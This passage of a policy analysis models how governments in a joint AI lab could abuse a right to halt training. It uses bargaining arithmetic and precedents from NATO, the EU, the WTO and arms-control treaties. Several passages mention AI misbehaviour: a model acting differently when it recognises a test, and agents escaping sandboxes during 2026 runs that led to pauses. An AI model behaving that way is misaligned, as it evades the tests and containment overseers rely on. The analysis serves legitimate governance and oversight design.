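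Most of *c* has to come from the delay, because idle machines cost comparatively little. By the earlier estimate, idling all of EFAI's planned public processors would cost about €550,000 a day. If nine members shared that cost equally and had no other costs, the payment for a 30-day halt would be about €6 million. The threat of a halt is worth more as the lab's work becomes more valuable.

A gain from the halt itself raises the price, and a large enough gain makes a deal impossible.

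| Member's gain per day (*g*) | Its own result from a 30-day halt | Payment under an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | Loses €300 million | €1.35 billion |
| €15 million | Gains €150 million | €1.58 billion |
| €150 million | Gains €4.2 billion | No deal, since the others would pay at most €3 billion |

A government racing to catch up with the lab could be in the position described at the bottom of the table, where it wants the halt more than the other members want to avoid it.

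### When the others should believe the threat

Suppose a member that gains nothing from a halt threatens one to extract payment. If the others refuse, carrying out the threat would cost it €300 million and bring in nothing, so they should expect it to back down. A one-off threat is credible only if the member's gain from the halt (*g*) exceeds what the halt costs it (*h*), or if the member can commit in advance to carrying out the threat.

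A member can make its threat credible by making a public promise. In February 2026, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, wrote on Facebook that his country would block an EU loan to Ukraine for "as long as Ukraine blocks the Druzhba pipeline", according to Times of Oman's *Hungary threatens veto of €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine* (2026). After that, he could not give way without embarrassment, and he faced an election in April. In the worked example, a promise makes the threat credible if breaking the promise would cost the member more than €300 million.

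A threat can be more believable when members deal with each other repeatedly. A member might accept a loss of €300 million to show that it will carry out its threats. This pays off if it raises the chance of one later payment of €1.35 billion by more than about 22 percentage points.

The other members can also build a reputation, for refusing to pay. Refusing costs them €1.65 billion more than paying, but is worthwhile if it prevents at least two later payments. If they paid, every government in a lab of nine would see that the first member to demand payment had succeeded, so later payments could go to different members.

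The other members could also punish a member that misuses a halt, for example by voting against its projects. But if they punish on suspicion, honest members will hesitate to order halts, and if they wait for proof, they may never punish anyone. Punishment also does little to deter a government that expects to lose office or leave the lab soon.

### Sweden's entry into NATO

In most real cases of hold-up, a government blocks a new step. NATO, for instance, can admit a country only if every existing member ratifies its entry. Sweden and Finland applied in May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Turkey objected that both countries restricted arms sales to it and tolerated supporters of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group that the EU and the US list as a terrorist organisation.

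The three countries signed a memorandum on these complaints in June 2022, and Sweden later tightened its terrorism laws. Turkey let Finland join in April 2023 but kept Sweden waiting. In July 2023, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan also demanded that the EU reopen Turkey's path to membership. The Turkish parliament approved Sweden's entry on 23 January 2024, and three days later the US government cleared a $23 billion sale of F-16 fighter jets and upgrades to Turkey.

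Hungary delayed Sweden's entry into NATO a month longer than Turkey did, without making a formal demand. Its politicians complained that Swedes had criticised Hungarian democracy. On 23 February 2024 Hungary agreed to buy four Swedish Gripen fighters, and its parliament approved Sweden's entry three days later. Sweden joined on 7 March, almost two years after applying.

Turkey's worry about the PKK was probably sincere, because it was decades old and Turkey treated Finland, which it accused of less, more leniently. But the F-16s it sought had nothing to do with Swedish policy and came from a third country. A member of a joint lab could likewise have a real safety concern and still demand an unrelated concession in return for setting it aside.

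### Hungary's vetoes on Ukraine

The EU's €90 billion loan to Ukraine was also a new step, but governments had already agreed to it once. In December 2025, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic promised not to block it if they did not have to take part. A month later, damage to the Druzhba pipeline cut off Russian oil to Hungary and Slovakia. On 20 February 2026, Hungary said it would veto the loan until the oil flowed again. Liboreiro (2026), in *EU accuses Hungary of disloyalty for vetoing €90 billion loan to Ukraine*, explains that only one of the loan's three regulations needed unanimity, but Hungary could hold up the loan by blocking that one.

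The governments disagreed about the facts. Orbán accused Ukraine of withholding the oil for political reasons, while Ukraine said Russian attacks were slowing the repairs. The Croatian pipeline operator Janaf said Hungary's supplies were secure anyway, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary to block €90bn EU loan for Ukraine*. Governments could easily disagree in the same way about whether a model is dangerous.

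Sweden's foreign minister suspected that the veto had more to do with the Hungarian election. According to Michigan Public's *EU offers to pay Ukraine to fix oil pipeline* (2026), the EU offered in March to pay for the repairs, so part of the concession would have come from the governments that Hungary was blocking. Orbán lost the election on 12 April. According to Michigan Public's *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026), the oil began to flow again on 23 April, and the EU approved the loan the same day, along with sanctions on Russia that Hungary and Slovakia had held up since February. The timing doesn't show whether the veto helped to restore the oil supply.

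His successor, Péter Magyar, was more cooperative. *Budapest Lifts Block on Ukraine Aid* (Zavadska, 2026) reported that by June his government had dropped Hungary's block on €6.6 billion of defence aid. But the government kept using the veto in Ukraine's membership talks, which the EU divides into six clusters of subjects. Every government must consent each time a cluster is opened.

Hungary let two clusters of Ukraine's EU accession talks open in the summer, then blocked the next two until Ukraine did more for its Hungarian minority. *A magyar kormány harmadszor is blokkolta Ukrajna EU-csatlakozási folyamatát* (Herczeg, 2026) reported a third refusal in early September. Ukraine's parliament then amended its education law as Hungary had asked, and the two clusters opened on 13 October.

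Hungary then held up the last two clusters without making a new demand. NV's *«Без змін». Венгрия вновь тормозит продвижение Украины к открытию кластеров* (2026) reports that Hungary wanted more time to study the documents, and quotes a Ukrainian official who considered the word "blocking" misleading. UNIAN's *Hungary Is Ready to Lift Its Veto on Ukraine's EU Accession* attributes the delay to domestic politics, because years of anti-Ukrainian rhetoric had made the decision awkward. Világgazdaság's *Miközben mindenki Magyar Péterre és a német kancellára figyelt Berlinben, Magyarország odavágott* (2026) notes that the lack of a stated condition made it harder to predict what would end the delay.

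On 20 November, EU ambassadors cleared the first stage for both clusters without discussion, according to UA.News' *Hungary has lifted its veto on moving forward with negotiations* (2026). A government that was really reading the documents would have behaved much like one that wanted its voters to see it resist. The delay also held up Moldova, which was not a party to the dispute.

Hungary may still try to halt Ukraine's EU accession talks, which are already under way. Magyar has said the talks could be suspended if Ukraine breaks its commitments to Hungary, according to *Hungary agrees to open final chapters of Ukraine's EU accession talks*, a report by the Russian state agency TASS.

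### Stopping work by refusing to renew it

The United States disabled the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, by blocking appointments to it. The body has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case, and the WTO can fill a seat only if no country objects. The US blocked a reappointment in 2016 and has blocked every appointment since 2017. As members' terms ended, too few remained to hear cases. EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) dates the end of guaranteed access to binding, two-stage dispute settlement to 11 December 2019. The US blocked the selection process for the 100th time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026).

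The US says the body exceeded its mandate. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) repeats that the WTO has not addressed fundamental US concerns. Other members have not yet found a reform that the US will accept. Administrations of both parties have kept up the block, which suggests that the complaint is sincere.

But the US also benefits, because a country that loses a case can appeal to the empty Appellate Body, and the ruling then never takes effect. The US did this in February 2026 with a ruling on its own tax credits, at the same meeting where it blocked appointments for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). In the model, this benefit is part of *g* and gives the US less reason to settle.

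Other WTO members, including China, Brazil and the EU, lowered *c* in 2020 by creating a substitute appeals arrangement. The WTO's head has urged Indonesia to join it (The Jakarta Post, *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform*, 2026). The arrangement binds only the countries that join, so it does not help against the US, which has not joined.

Another WTO measure ended in 2026 without anyone ordering it to stop. Since 1998, WTO members had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads. *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reports that this agreement lapsed on 30 March, when members failed to reach consensus. The EU's economic sanctions on Russia likewise expire every six months unless all 27 governments renew them. In January 2025, Hungary held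 up a renewal until the European Commission issued a statement on Hungary's energy security.

A joint lab could create the same opportunity by accident. If approvals expire and renewal requires unanimity, each member can stop a training programme by withholding its vote. If renewal required six votes instead, four members would have to withhold theirs together.

### Paying one deputy to end a parliament

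The liberum veto in the parliament of Poland–Lithuania is the closest precedent for a single member's right to stop work in progress. One deputy could end a session by objecting, which voided everything the session had passed but left older laws in force.

Poland's liberum veto began as a way to block a new step. In 1652 a deputy, Władysław Siciński, refused to let a session continue past its time limit, and historians usually think he acted for a powerful nobleman, Janusz Radziwiłł. By 1669 a deputy had used the veto to end a session early. Between 1573 and 1763, about a third of some 150 parliaments passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. Under Augustus III, who reigned for the last 30 of those years, only one parliament passed any laws. The constitution of 1791 abolished the veto, but Poland's neighbours had already taken part of its territory in 1772, and they had divided up the rest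 by 1795.

Foreign powers bribed deputies to break up sessions, which was cheap because the deputy lost little personally while the harm fell on the whole country. A joint lab's rivals could similarly bribe a member to call a halt. If a 30-day halt costs a member €300 million, a rival could buy one for slightly more than that, and would profit if delaying the lab by a month was worth €1 billion to the rival. It would probably approach the member with the smallest stake in the lab, whose *h* is lowest.

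The comparison with Poland has limits. The veto was only one cause of Poland's weakness, and it destroyed a whole session's work, whereas a lab can resume training from a saved copy. Governments are also harder to bribe than individual deputies, though an ally could offer a government a trade deal or military protection without calling it payment.

### Unused vetoes, and votes for sale

Governments used their power to block in these cases, but often they don't. By the end of September 2022, 28 of NATO's 30 members had ratified Sweden's entry, and only Turkey and Hungary held out. Similarly, no government used the EU's emergency brake in criminal law in the years Öberg reviewed.

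Hold-up could be a regular problem for a joint lab even if each member rarely held out. Two holdouts among 30 members is a rate of about 7%. If each of nine members had a 7% chance of holding out on a major decision, independently of the others, there would be a 46% chance that at least one did.

Reputation restrains some governments more than others. Allies can refuse to help a member that overuses its veto, as Britain found when it invoked the Luxembourg compromise in 1982. In 2026, Hungary and Slovakia both lost their oil supplies, but only Hungary went back on the December deal over the Ukraine loan. The EU's leaders accused Orbán of disloyalty, yet he kept up the veto for another two months. More recently, several governments that dislike a new €45 billion loan to Ukraine have asked to opt out of it, according to The Irish Times' *Viktor Orbán may be gone, but Europe’s Ukraine funding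 headache remains* (2026). An opt-out harms the other members less than a veto would.

Abolishing the halt right wouldn't end hold-up either, because members can also sell their votes to approve a run. If a training run needs six votes out of nine, four members can refuse to let it start and ask for a payment. They can keep refusing for as long as they like, as the US has done at the WTO. Suppose they delay a run for a year, and each day again costs the other five members €100 million and the four €10 million together. By the formula, the payment would be €16.4 billion, or about €4.1 billion for each of the four. A single member that could halt a run for only four days could ask for €180 million.

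The four opponents would have to stay together, though. If the other five members already support the run, they need only one more vote and can make a deal with whichever opponent asks for the least. The other three would get nothing, so each of the four has a reason to settle early. A member with a halt right has no such competition. The lab can't get round that member's halt by making a deal with someone else, and after it settles with that member, the next one may make the same demand.

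A member with the right to halt training can also time a halt to its advantage. Before a run starts, the lab has spent little on it and can still change the plan. A few weeks before it ends, governments may have promised the model to their hospitals and companies, and each day of delay costs more than it would have at the start.

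## Rules that limit the abuse of a halt right

A treaty can reduce the payment a member can demand for calling off a halt by shortening the halt, penalizing misuse, reducing what the member gains from the delay, or forbidding the payment. Each of these rules also puts a burden on a member whose warning is honest.

### Expiry and extensions

Automatic expiry is the simplest safeguard. In the earlier bargaining example, each day of a halt costs the other members €100 million and the halting member €10 million. If halts end after seven days instead of 30, the payment to the halting member falls from €1.35 billion to €315 million. If the treaty also raises that member's cost to €60 million a day, the payment falls to €140 million.

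| Length of halt and member's own cost | Payment under an equal split | Member's loss if it carries out the threat | Loss as a share of one payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, €10 million a day | €1.35 billion | €300 million | 22% |
| 7 days, €10 million a day | €315 million | €70 million | 22% |
| 7 days, €60 million a day | €140 million | €420 million | 300% |

Expiry makes the threat smaller but no less believable, because carrying it out still costs the member only 22% of one later payment. At €60 million a day, carrying out the threat costs as much as three later payments. The higher cost also makes bribery harder. If delaying the lab by a month is worth €1 billion to a rival, a week's delay is worth about €233 million, which is enough to cover a member's loss of €70 million but not €420 million.

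Making a halt expire after seven days achieves little if the same member can order another on the eighth, so the treaty should require new evidence for a second halt of the same run. The drawback is that an honest member may need more than seven days to reproduce a rare fault.

The treaty could also require more votes for each successive extension. For example, one member could halt a run for seven days, two could extend the halt by 14 days, and four could extend it by another 30. A member seeking payment would then need accomplices to extend the halt, and would probably have to share the money with them. But by the earlier figures for monthly reviews, fewer than four members notice a danger 48% of the time, so an honest member would often have to persuade others during the first three weeks. Allies might also lend each other votes, as Britain did for Germany in the 1985 dispute over cereal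 prices.

### Reasons and evidence

The treaty could require a member ordering a halt to give a written safety ground from an agreed list, such as an unexpected capability, an escape from a test environment or a suspected theft of weights. This would rule out halts openly about tariffs and make it harder for a member to change its reason later. It would do little against a government willing to lie. The list would also need an entry for unexplained behaviour, since early warnings are often vague, and a dishonest member could use that entry too.

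A member's reason for a halt is more useful if it has to rest on something the member has learned since the last checkpoint. This would prevent a member from holding back an old concern until the lab was most vulnerable. If a day's delay costs the others €200 million near the end of a run, the €140 million payment rises to €490 million.

Independent reviewers could check secret evidence without showing it to the other governments. For example, three technical experts with security clearance could read a member's intelligence in a sealed room and report only whether it supports the halt. This would make it riskier for a member to justify a halt by inventing a plot to steal the weights. However, the intelligence may belong to an ally that won't let the reviewers see it. The treaty could allow a halt in that case but end it after two days, which would limit bluffing but also cut short some halts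 based on true warnings.

The reviewers also need funding that no member can withhold. In November 2026, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget. It planned to pause operational activities in December, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). By October, the US had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year. The unpaid remainder made up about two-thirds of the shortfall.

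Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that no contributor should provide more than 20% of the money for their proposed independent body, and that the body should have two years of funding committed before it publishes its first judgement. The US share of the OPCW's budget is barely above 20%, so the cap would have made little difference there. The US had also committed to pay, so a joint lab should collect the reviewers' budget in advance rather than rely on commitments.

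### Limits and penalties

A limit on the number of halts would stop a member from interrupting the lab repeatedly. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each monthly review, an honest member has a 2% chance of raising more than two in a year, so a limit of two would rarely affect it. But if all nine members used both of their seven-day halts, one after another, the lab would still lose 126 days. A member that had used up its halts could not act alone against a real danger, and the others might schedule a risky run for then. The lab could reduce this problem by not counting halts that the reviewers find reasonable.

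Charging a member a fee for a baseless halt is the most direct way to raise that member's cost of halting. If reviewers recognise only half of strategic halts, the fee would have to be €100 million a day, or €700 million for a week, to add €50 million a day to the expected cost of a strategic halt.

Honest members would also have to worry about this fee. Under the earlier figures, when one member raises an alarm before the others have looked, the chance of danger is 7.5%, so the alarm is usually false. If the reviewers wrongly condemn one honest false alarm in 20, the member's expected fee per alarm is about €32 million. A rich government might ignore that, but a poor one has to consider the worst case, a €700 million fee, which is 7% of a €10 billion annual budget and 0.07% of a €1 trillion one. A poor member may also have fewer evaluators and lawyers, so its honest warnings are more likely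 to look baseless.

If the fee stopped the four poorest members from ever ordering a halt, the other five would still notice 92% of dangers, compared with 99% for all nine. The loss would be greater if one of the four had evidence that nobody else had.

Lower fees for poorer members would be fairer, but they would make those members cheaper to bribe, since a rival could reimburse the fee. Another penalty is to suspend a member's right to halt alone, so that for a year it can order a halt only with a second member's support. A rival can't reimburse a suspension, and the member can still pass on a warning.

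### Taking away the gain

These penalties may not be enough if a member gains a lot from the delay itself. In the earlier example of a government racing to catch up with the lab, each day of delay was worth €150 million to the government. A seven-day halt would therefore leave it €980 million better off, after its own costs of €10 million a day. If it had to stop comparable work at home during the halt, the gain would largely disappear and it would lose €70 million.

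This rule also tests whether a member believes its own warning. A government that considers a type of training too dangerous for the joint lab should be willing to stop that training in its own country. But the warning might concern a fault that exists only in the lab, such as a gap in its network controls. Stopping the national work would then serve no safety purpose, so the reviewers should be able to grant an exemption. The rule would also need inspections and would have to cover companies as well as government labs. It would be hard to enforce against a secret military programme.

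Members could also ban concessions made in return for lifting a halt. A ban would make it easier for the other governments to refuse a demand, because they could point to the treaty. But a deal would leave both sides better off than a halt, so they would have a strong reason to make the deal secretly. They could also disguise it as two unrelated decisions, as with Turkey's approval of Sweden's entry into NATO and the US approval of F-16 sales to Turkey.

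A ban shouldn't prevent genuine safety measures, such as extra computing time to repeat a test. The lab could allow the extra time if the member requests it in its written grounds and evaluators from all nine states can use it.

### Two treaties on inspections

Arms-control negotiators had a similar problem, since a state might demand an inspection in order to harass or spy on another. Two treaties solve this in opposite ways.

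Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets the convention's Executive Council stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty instead requires its Executive Council to approve an inspection before it can proceed. That treaty is not in force because all 44 listed states must ratify it first, according to the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996).

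| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| If the Council doesn't act | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Votes needed | Three-quarters (31 of 41) to stop it | 30 of 51 to approve it |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Possible penalties for abuse | Paying some of the costs | Paying for preparations; suspension of the right to request inspections or sit on the Council |
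| Equivalent in the nine-member lab | Seven of the other eight can cancel a halt | Six must agree to order one |

The chemical weapons inspection rules seem designed to stop a suspected country's allies from protecting it. To block an inspection, they would need 31 votes within 12 hours, and the Council's discussions must not delay the inspectors. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. To discourage abuse, the accuser has to provide the information behind its suspicion, and the Council later reviews whether the accuser misused its right to request an inspection.

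ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes how negotiators of the test ban argued until almost the end about whether inspections should go ahead by default. The US wanted a "red light" system, in which an inspection would go ahead unless a majority of the Council voted to stop it, because it feared that a debate would give a violator time to destroy evidence. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel were more worried about harassment and spying, so they wanted a "green light" system, in which two-thirds or three-quarters of the Council would have to approve each inspection. The chair of the talks proposed requiring a simple majority of 26 votes to approve an inspection. China argued that an inspection was a matter of substance and should need two-thirds, or 34 votes. The final threshold was 30 votes, halfway between the two proposals.

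The deadlines address the US concern about delay. A state accused of a test has 72 hours to explain itself. According to FAS's *Article IV*, which explains the text from the US side, this gives the Council time to use the explanation before its 96-hour deadline for voting. A state that stalls risks a vote without its explanation. Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

Continuing an inspection takes fewer votes than starting one. An inspection continues past 25 days unless 26 members vote to end it, and 26 votes can extend it beyond 60 days. By then the inspectors have reported from the site, so the Council no longer has to rely on the accuser. A joint lab could copy this by letting a member extend a halt without other members' support once the reviewers have confirmed that member's evidence.

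The negotiators also disagreed about secret evidence. China and Pakistan opposed requests based on national intelligence, because only a few states could collect it and the others couldn't check it. The US refused to give up using it, and the final text allows requests to use relevant technical information that a state has obtained in line with international law. Australia had proposed that if a request used data from the shared monitoring network, the inspection would go ahead unless two-thirds of the Council objected, but if it relied only on national intelligence, two-thirds would have to approve. A two-day limit on halts for which the reviewers can't see the evidence similarly restricts action based on evidence that others can't check.

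In a joint lab, the test-ban rule would require six members to vote for a halt, the same number needed for approval. By the earlier figures, six or more members would notice a danger at only 10% of reviews, so the lab would rarely halt in time. The chemical weapons rule keeps halting easy but lets members cancel an obviously abusive halt if nearly all of them agree.

#### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

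The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* calls challenge inspections one of the Chemical Weapons Convention's "most innovative features", but no state had requested one by 2021. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged governments to set a precedent.

Governments have had occasions to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the convention's early years, the US repeatedly accused Iran of violations but did not ask for an inspection. In 2018, the US led a missile strike on Syrian chemical weapons sites. Paul Walker of Green Cross International asked why it had not requested an inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them, a question discussed in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). In November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents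 in Ukraine and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible, which is a different procedure from a challenge inspection (the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

Several explanations are plausible, though it is hard to say which matters most. The accuser has to hand over information that might expose a source. The accused gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive, and can claim innocence if they find nothing. The accused might also retaliate with a request of its own. A government can avoid these risks by asking for clarification or making its accusation in a speech.

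This record is only weak evidence that members of a joint lab wouldn't abuse a halt right that is easy to trigger. A challenge inspection mainly burdens one state, whereas a halt stops work that all the members want, which gives them a reason to offer concessions to end it. The record raises more concern that members would hold back honest warnings. Governments with serious suspicions have not requested challenge inspections even though the penalties are mild, and heavy penalties would probably make members even less willing to use a halt right.

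### Contract rules for an outside supervisor

Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the power to stop work at a private lab to an outside supervisor, under a contract with the lab. The supervisor could stop only the actions on a short published list: starting a training run above a computing threshold, releasing a model above a capability level, and letting agents operate outside a sandbox. Further rules, which they leave to a later stage, would limit the supervisor as well as the lab:

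- The contract states what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts, and the lab has a fast right of appeal.
- The record of every override includes a name and a reason, and is public.
- Someone reviews the supervisor's decisions not to act.
- Supervisors serve fixed terms, declare their interests, take technical advice from outside the lab and wait before accepting a job there.
- Any limit on their access to the lab goes on the public record.

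The rule on decisions not to act would be especially useful in a joint lab. Penalties for baseless halts make it safer for a government with doubts to stay silent. If the lab also recorded which governments had seen an alarming result and done nothing, staying silent would carry some risk too.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge a decision by the information available at the time. They warn that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A joint lab should therefore call a halt baseless only if the member had no reasonable grounds for it at the time, whether or not the danger turns out to be real.

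They also acknowledge that a company facing a costly stop can withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work elsewhere, so the contract is weakest when it matters most. Eight governments could do the same to escape a halt called by the ninth, and a member facing a fee could leave to avoid paying it. The test-ban treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal. In a joint lab, a notice period longer than any halt and its subsequent review combined would prevent most of these escapes.

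### A sample clause

A halt clause for the nine-member lab might combine these rules as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Any member can halt a named run for seven days. It must file a safety ground based on evidence it has obtained since the last checkpoint, and lab staff help it to do so if it asks.
2. Within 12 hours, seven of the other eight members can cancel the halt as abusive. They must publish their reasons.
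3. Three independent reviewers see the evidence within 24 hours. If the member withholds it, the halt ends after two days.
4. Two members can extend the halt by 14 days, and four by another 30. If the reviewers confirm the danger, the halting member needs no ally for the first extension.
5. During the halt, the member stops comparable training in its own country, unless the reviewers agree that the fault exists only in the lab.
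6. Each member can order two halts a year. Halts that the reviewers find reasonable don't count.
7. A member that had no reasonable ground pays €100 million for each day of the halt, or less if it is poor. For a year, it can order a halt only with a second member's support.
8. Nobody can give or accept anything in return for ending a halt, except safety measures that are on file and open to all members.

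Suppose a small member with no AI programme of its own finds that a partly trained model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and halts the training run. Lab staff help it file its reason for the halt, and the reviewers see the test results the same day. Five governments vote to cancel the halt, two short of the seven needed. On the fifth day, engineers trace the behaviour to a mistake in the test's instructions, so nobody extends the halt and the run resumes after a week. The halt has cost the other members €700 million and the small member €70 million. The reviewers find the alarm reasonable, so the member pays no fee and can still use both of its halts for the year.

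If the same member's warning had come from an ally's intelligence service that refused to share the evidence, the halt would have ended after two days under the clause, even if the threat was real.

Now suppose a larger member has a national AI programme and a tariff dispute with the state that hosts the data centre. It halts a run three weeks before the end, saying that spies are trying to steal the weights, and shows the reviewers a genuine intelligence report. Without the clause, a 30-day halt could have earned it €4.2 billion by helping its own programme catch up, but the clause requires it to stop that programme too. No other member supports an extension, so the halt lasts only a week. The reviewers then discover that the member received the report eight months ago and has since voted for the run. It has to pay €700 million and, for a year, it cannot halt a run alone.

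If it had expected a 50% chance of paying that fee, it would have estimated its own cost at €60 million a day. Each day of delay cost the others €100 million, so an equal split of the gain from calling off the halt would have paid it €140 million.

A more careful government could still evade the clause. If the intelligence report had arrived the same week, the reviewers would have had no reason to call the halt baseless, and the member would have lost only €70 million. The host state might lower its tariffs six months later, and nobody could prove that the cut was connected to the halt.

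## What it should take to end a pause

The rule for ending a pause can matter more than the rule for starting one. A halt under the sample clause can last at most 51 days, made up of an initial seven days and extensions of 14 and 30. The run would then restart even if engineers had confirmed a danger and not yet found a fix. If the treaty instead kept the run stopped until members voted to resume it, the lab could stay closed for years over a danger that didn't exist.

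Suppose a member has halted a run, and the nine members vote each month on whether it is safe to continue. As in the earlier voting examples, each judges correctly 70% of the time.

| How the pause ends | Members needed to prolong it | Chance that a safe run stays stopped at the first vote | Chance that an unsafe run restarts at the first vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lapses unless five extend it | Five | 10% | 10% |
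| It lasts until six lift it | Four | 27% | 2.5% |
| It lasts until all nine agree | One | 96% | 0.002% |

If members judge afresh at every vote, a safe run waits about six weeks on average under the six-vote rule and about two years under unanimity. Four governments that always vote against restarting could block the run forever under the six-vote rule, and one could do so under unanimity. When a pause lapses by default, five governments have to keep voting to extend it, and an absence helps those who want to restart.

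In the earlier figures for false alarms, the time lost depends heavily on how a pause ends. If any one member can halt a safe run but each halt lapses after seven days, the lab is paused about 8% of the time. If a halt takes two members but ending it takes all nine, the lab is paused nearly two-thirds of the time. If a halt takes two members and resuming takes six, the figure is about 9%, so the slower restart roughly offsets the time saved by making a halt harder.

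### A second approval vote

If resuming a run takes six votes, the same as starting it, any halt leads to a second approval vote. Suppose six governments approved a run and three opposed it, and one of the three halts it a week later. All six supporters have to vote yes again. If an election has replaced one of those governments, the run may stay stopped even though nobody has learned anything new about the model.

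If each supporter has a 5% chance of dropping out for such a reason, one halt has a 26% chance of ending the run. Three opponents with two halts each could halt the run six times in a year, and it would have a 16% chance of surviving all six.

There is still a good argument for requiring six votes to resume. A member that orders a halt only forces a new vote, and keeping the run stopped takes four members, the same number that could have blocked it at the start. If five supporters were too few to start the run, they are also too few to resume it on the same evidence. A lower threshold would also let the run continue after a former supporter changed its mind because of a bad test result, which is when a halt is most useful.

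The main argument against this is that the costs change during a run. In the earlier example, stopping a nearly finished run permanently was five times as costly as refusing it at the start, so five votes were enough to continue. Four members could also exploit the higher cost of delay to demand payment. If a month's pause near the end costs the other five a combined €200 million a day and the four a combined €10 million, splitting the savings from restarting equally would mean paying the four €2.85 billion. Even a government that only wants three days of tests may not ask for them if doing so could end the whole run.

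The treaty could make the threshold for ending a pause depend on what the independent reviewers find. If they find no fault, the pause lapses without a vote. If they confirm a danger, six members have to agree to restart. If they can't tell, the pause continues only while five members renew it each month. Members would then hold a second approval vote only when the evidence had changed. Governments would fight over who sat on the review panel, as they would over the technical committee in a lab modelled on the Seabed Authority. But that seems better than letting every pause reopen the original decision.

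### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, has kept a pause in place for four decades. Changing its catch limits requires a three-quarters majority of the members voting yes or no. In July 1982 it voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set the limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season. The decision called for a review by 1990, but the zero limits did not depend on the review and had no expiry date.

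The same three-quarters rule applies to lifting the moratorium. In the nine-member lab, it would take seven votes to impose a pause and seven to end it, so three members could keep a pause in place.

The Commission's scientists developed a method for calculating safe catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994 but did not put into use. Members also wanted rules on inspection and enforcement, and they never agreed on them. Those who wanted to resume whaling had met one condition and then faced another. Opponents had reason to be cautious, since earlier catch limits had failed to prevent the collapse of several whale populations.

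In 2006 the members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, and 33 votes was 16 short of the number needed to end the moratorium. In 2018, Japan proposed a return to limited commercial whaling and lost by 41 votes to 27. A simple-majority rule would therefore have kept the moratorium in 2018, but might have ended it in 2006.

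Japan announced its departure in December 2018, left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where it had caught whales for years under the treaty's exception for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice had ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for purposes of scientific research. Norway avoided the moratorium more easily, by objecting to the 1982 decision within the time the treaty allowed. The moratorium therefore never bound Norway, which resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

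A state that leaves a joint lab could train models without the other members' inspectors. This could endanger every other member, unlike Japan's whaling in its own waters. A pause that is very hard to lift may lead members to leave, and so may protect the others less than its voting threshold suggests. The lab should also attach a consequence to its review date. For example, the pause could end on that date unless members confirm that a stated condition remains unmet.

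### What the lab has to prove

Suppose a month of tests leaves a 5% chance that a halted run is dangerous. If continuing an unsafe run is 100 times as harmful as stopping a safe one, the run should resume only if that chance is below about 1%. The run therefore stays stopped if its supporters have to show that the chance is that low, but it restarts if its opponents have to show that danger is more likely than not. The outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof whenever the chance is between about 1% and 50%.

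Supporters of ending a pause are usually better placed than opponents to provide evidence, especially if they run the lab from day to day. OpenAI puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue when its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert. It says the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

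The member that ordered the pause should have to say within a few days which test results would satisfy it. It should be able to add a condition later only if the tests reveal a new problem. Otherwise, it could prolong the pause indefinitely by adding conditions.

The condition for ending a pause could be that the lab has repaired the fault that caused it, or that the whole system is safe. A repair is much easier to check, but OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that it may not be enough. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI isolated its research workloads more strictly and gathered more evidence of alignment before it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September an agent got out through a different gap.

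OpenAI published its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, during the second pause. They require documentation before a run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. By then OpenAI had fixed the original fault and closed the other ways out that its agents had found, but it had not claimed to have shown that its models were safe.

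OpenAI had also cut training off from the live internet, as *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. Removing something the model could misuse is often more convincing than fixing a fault, because it also protects against similar faults that nobody has found. Members of a joint lab could accept the removal as grounds for resuming training even if engineers still disagreed about the cause of the problem.

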